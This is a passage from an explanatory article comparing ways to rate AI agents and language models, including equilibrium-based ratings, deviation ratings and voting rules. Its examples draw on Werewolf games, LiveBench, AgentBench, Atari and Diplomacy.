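The two methods rank the models in the same order, perhaps partly because a single model was best almost everywhere. In another analysis, replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the team's results in all four roles. If one model has the highest win rate in every role, both model players always choose it, and the role player's payoff is zero for every role. Maximum entropy then weights the roles equally, and each model's rating is its average shortfall from the leader. The main difference from an average win rate is then that the one seer counts as much as the four villagers combined.

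Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think the equilibrium method separates the top models better than traditional ratings do, but the Elo ratings above separate the first two more clearly. The equilibrium ratings do have the advantage that they can be broken down by role. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as seer.

The head-to-head results contain no cycles. The researchers found about two cycles per sample when they drew only 1,000 games, compared with 0.05 in samples of the full size. The cycles in the smaller samples therefore look like noise, similar to the false cycles that could appear among closely matched chess checkpoints. The equilibrium evaluation could hardly have found a cycle in direct play, because its payoffs start from each model's average win rate in a role, and averages in a single role can always be ranked.

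Those averages also don't show which models work well together, and neither do the team Elo ratings for capture the flag. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried to rank all 28 pairs of models but found the results too close to rank them. They suggest missing data as a cause, since 48% of the comparisons between pairs were empty. But their definition excludes comparisons between two pairs that share a model, which make up 336 of the 756 possible entries, so at most 32 of the 368 empty entries reflect a lack of games.

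Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says the two Gemini models notice when a player's votes contradict that player's public claims. Game Arena's simpler statistics neither confirm nor rule this out, because every model identified other players' roles with a precision of about 0.65. Votes don't reliably show what a model has worked out, because models tend to vote with the group to avoid giving themselves away.

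The ranking only measures how these eight models perform when they play one another. Although the role player can pick the most revealing role, it cannot add new opponents, and the evaluation did not include a player trained to exploit the top-ranked model's habits.

### Ratings that copies cannot change

Nash averaging gives the same scores when someone adds an exact copy of an agent, but in larger games, scores based on the maximum-entropy equilibrium can change. If we add an exact copy of Y to the example with X and Y, this equilibrium puts more weight on Y's style of play, and X's rating falls from −1.4 to −1.7 although no win rate has changed.

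Liu and colleagues trace the problem to how entropy counts strategies. With two strategies, A and B, entropy is highest when each gets half the weight. If there are nine copies of B, entropy is highest when each of the ten strategies gets a tenth, so B gets nine tenths in total. They replace ordinary entropy with a measure that treats strategies with the same payoffs as one.

They tested this on 17 language models and 500 prompts, with the third player choosing a prompt instead of a role. When they added up to 500 redundant prompts on which the top model did badly, its Elo rank fell sharply, but its equilibrium rank did not change. That model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also judged the answers, so the ranking is doubtful as a comparison of the models. This matters less for testing the effect of redundant prompts.

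Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid choosing a single equilibrium. For each strategy $a'$ of player $p$, they calculate the deviation gain, which is what the player would gain by always playing it instead of following the device:

$$\delta_p(a') = \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\left[u_p(a', a_{-p}) - u_p(a)\right]$$

The ratings then come from a series of linear programs:

1. Find the distribution $\sigma$ that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
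2. Fix the gains that cannot go any lower. These are the ratings of those strategies.
3. Repeat with the remaining strategies until each has a rating.

The gains are unique, even though several distributions may produce them. In the example, the seer role gets a rating of 0, and the villager role and both models each get −0.86 percentage points. X and Y tie because each is the better model in one role.

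Adding a copy of Y does not change the ratings. The copy has the same deviation gain as Y under every distribution, so it adds no new condition, and the device can split Y's recommendations between Y and the copy in any way without affecting anyone's gain. The same argument applies to copies of a role, so a game with forty villagers would give the same ratings if the win rates stayed the same.

The ratings measure how well a strategy does when a player always uses it, not how well it does when the device recommends it. At the crossing, always waiting loses 0.5 compared with obeying the light, and always going loses 2, so waiting ranks first. The 2022 ratings put going first, because a driver who goes on green does well.

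Marris and colleagues present deviation ratings as a generalisation of Nash averaging. The two methods agree up to a constant when a zero-sum table has one equilibrium, but they can differ when it has several. Suppose A and B tie, A beats C by a margin of 0.4 and B beats C by 0.1. Nash averaging mixes A and B equally and gives C a score of −0.25, while the deviation rating procedure minimises C's gain and gives −0.4.

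In August 2024 data from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, four models tied for first under deviation ratings. Each did well at something different. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, was good at generating code, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. Picking a single winner would require deciding which tasks matter more.

### Voting instead of equilibria

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents, and combines the rankings with a voting rule. It criticizes Nash averaging against tasks on three grounds.

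The method needs scores on a common scale. On raw Atari scores, the equilibrium would put all its weight on a skiing game, only because that game's scores are large negative numbers. The method also discards most of the data. Even with rescaled scores, it used only four of 54 Atari games to compare eight learning agents. On AgentBench, which has eight tasks for language models, it put 86.5% of its weight on web shopping, the only task in which GPT-4 did not come first. In the resulting ranking, GPT-4 tied with the generally weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finally, the result depends heavily on which players are included. After the researchers added a human and a random player to the Atari data, the equilibrium again used four games, but only one was the same as before.

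Voting doesn't require a common scale, uses every task, and lets the evaluator decide how much each task counts. Some voting rules always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, meaning an agent that beats each other agent in a majority of votes, and some of these are also unaffected by copies of an agent. Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which has both properties. Its result is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game whose payoffs are the vote margins between agents.

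Voting discards the size of each difference. If each of the four villager seats and the seer seat in the example counts as one vote, X beats Y by 4 to 1, even though X leads by only 2 points as a villager and trails by 6 as the seer.

Many voting rules also need more complete data than large competitions provide. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, address this by fitting a rating $\theta_a$ to each agent so as to minimise

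$$\sum_{a,b} N(a,b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}}$$

where $N(a,b)$ is the number of votes that rank $a$ above $b$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the penalty rises. A vote that contradicts the ratings costs at most 1, however far apart the two agents are, whereas in an Elo fit the cost keeps growing. Suppose two votes rank the agents A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each rival by 3 to 2, but A wins seven of its ten pairwise comparisons and C only six, so Elo puts A first. The new method puts C first. Lanctot and colleagues prove that the best possible fit always gives a Condorcet winner the highest rating, though the usual fitting procedure does not always find that fit.

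They tested it on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, played by 52,958 people. An empirical game with all these players would have more than $10^{33}$ combinations. Each game has 21 pairs of players, and a random ranking would get 10.5 of them wrong on average. On games held back for testing, the new ratings got about 8.1 wrong, slightly fewer than Elo's 8.3.

Liu and colleagues reply to the case for voting by pointing out that voting rules can ignore copies of a candidate but not copies of a vote. On a leaderboard where anyone can submit prompts, a developer could send in many versions of a prompt that suits their model. Lanctot and colleagues consider the effect of repeated tasks useful because it lets an evaluator give a task more weight. Their position makes sense when the evaluator chooses the tasks, but an open leaderboard needs protection from copies of both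 models and tasks. The three-player game also partly answers the complaint about harsh task selection, since its third player looks for tasks that separate the models instead of tasks they all fail.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues applied two voting rules to the same Werewolf games, and both gave the same ranking of the eight models as the equilibrium ratings.
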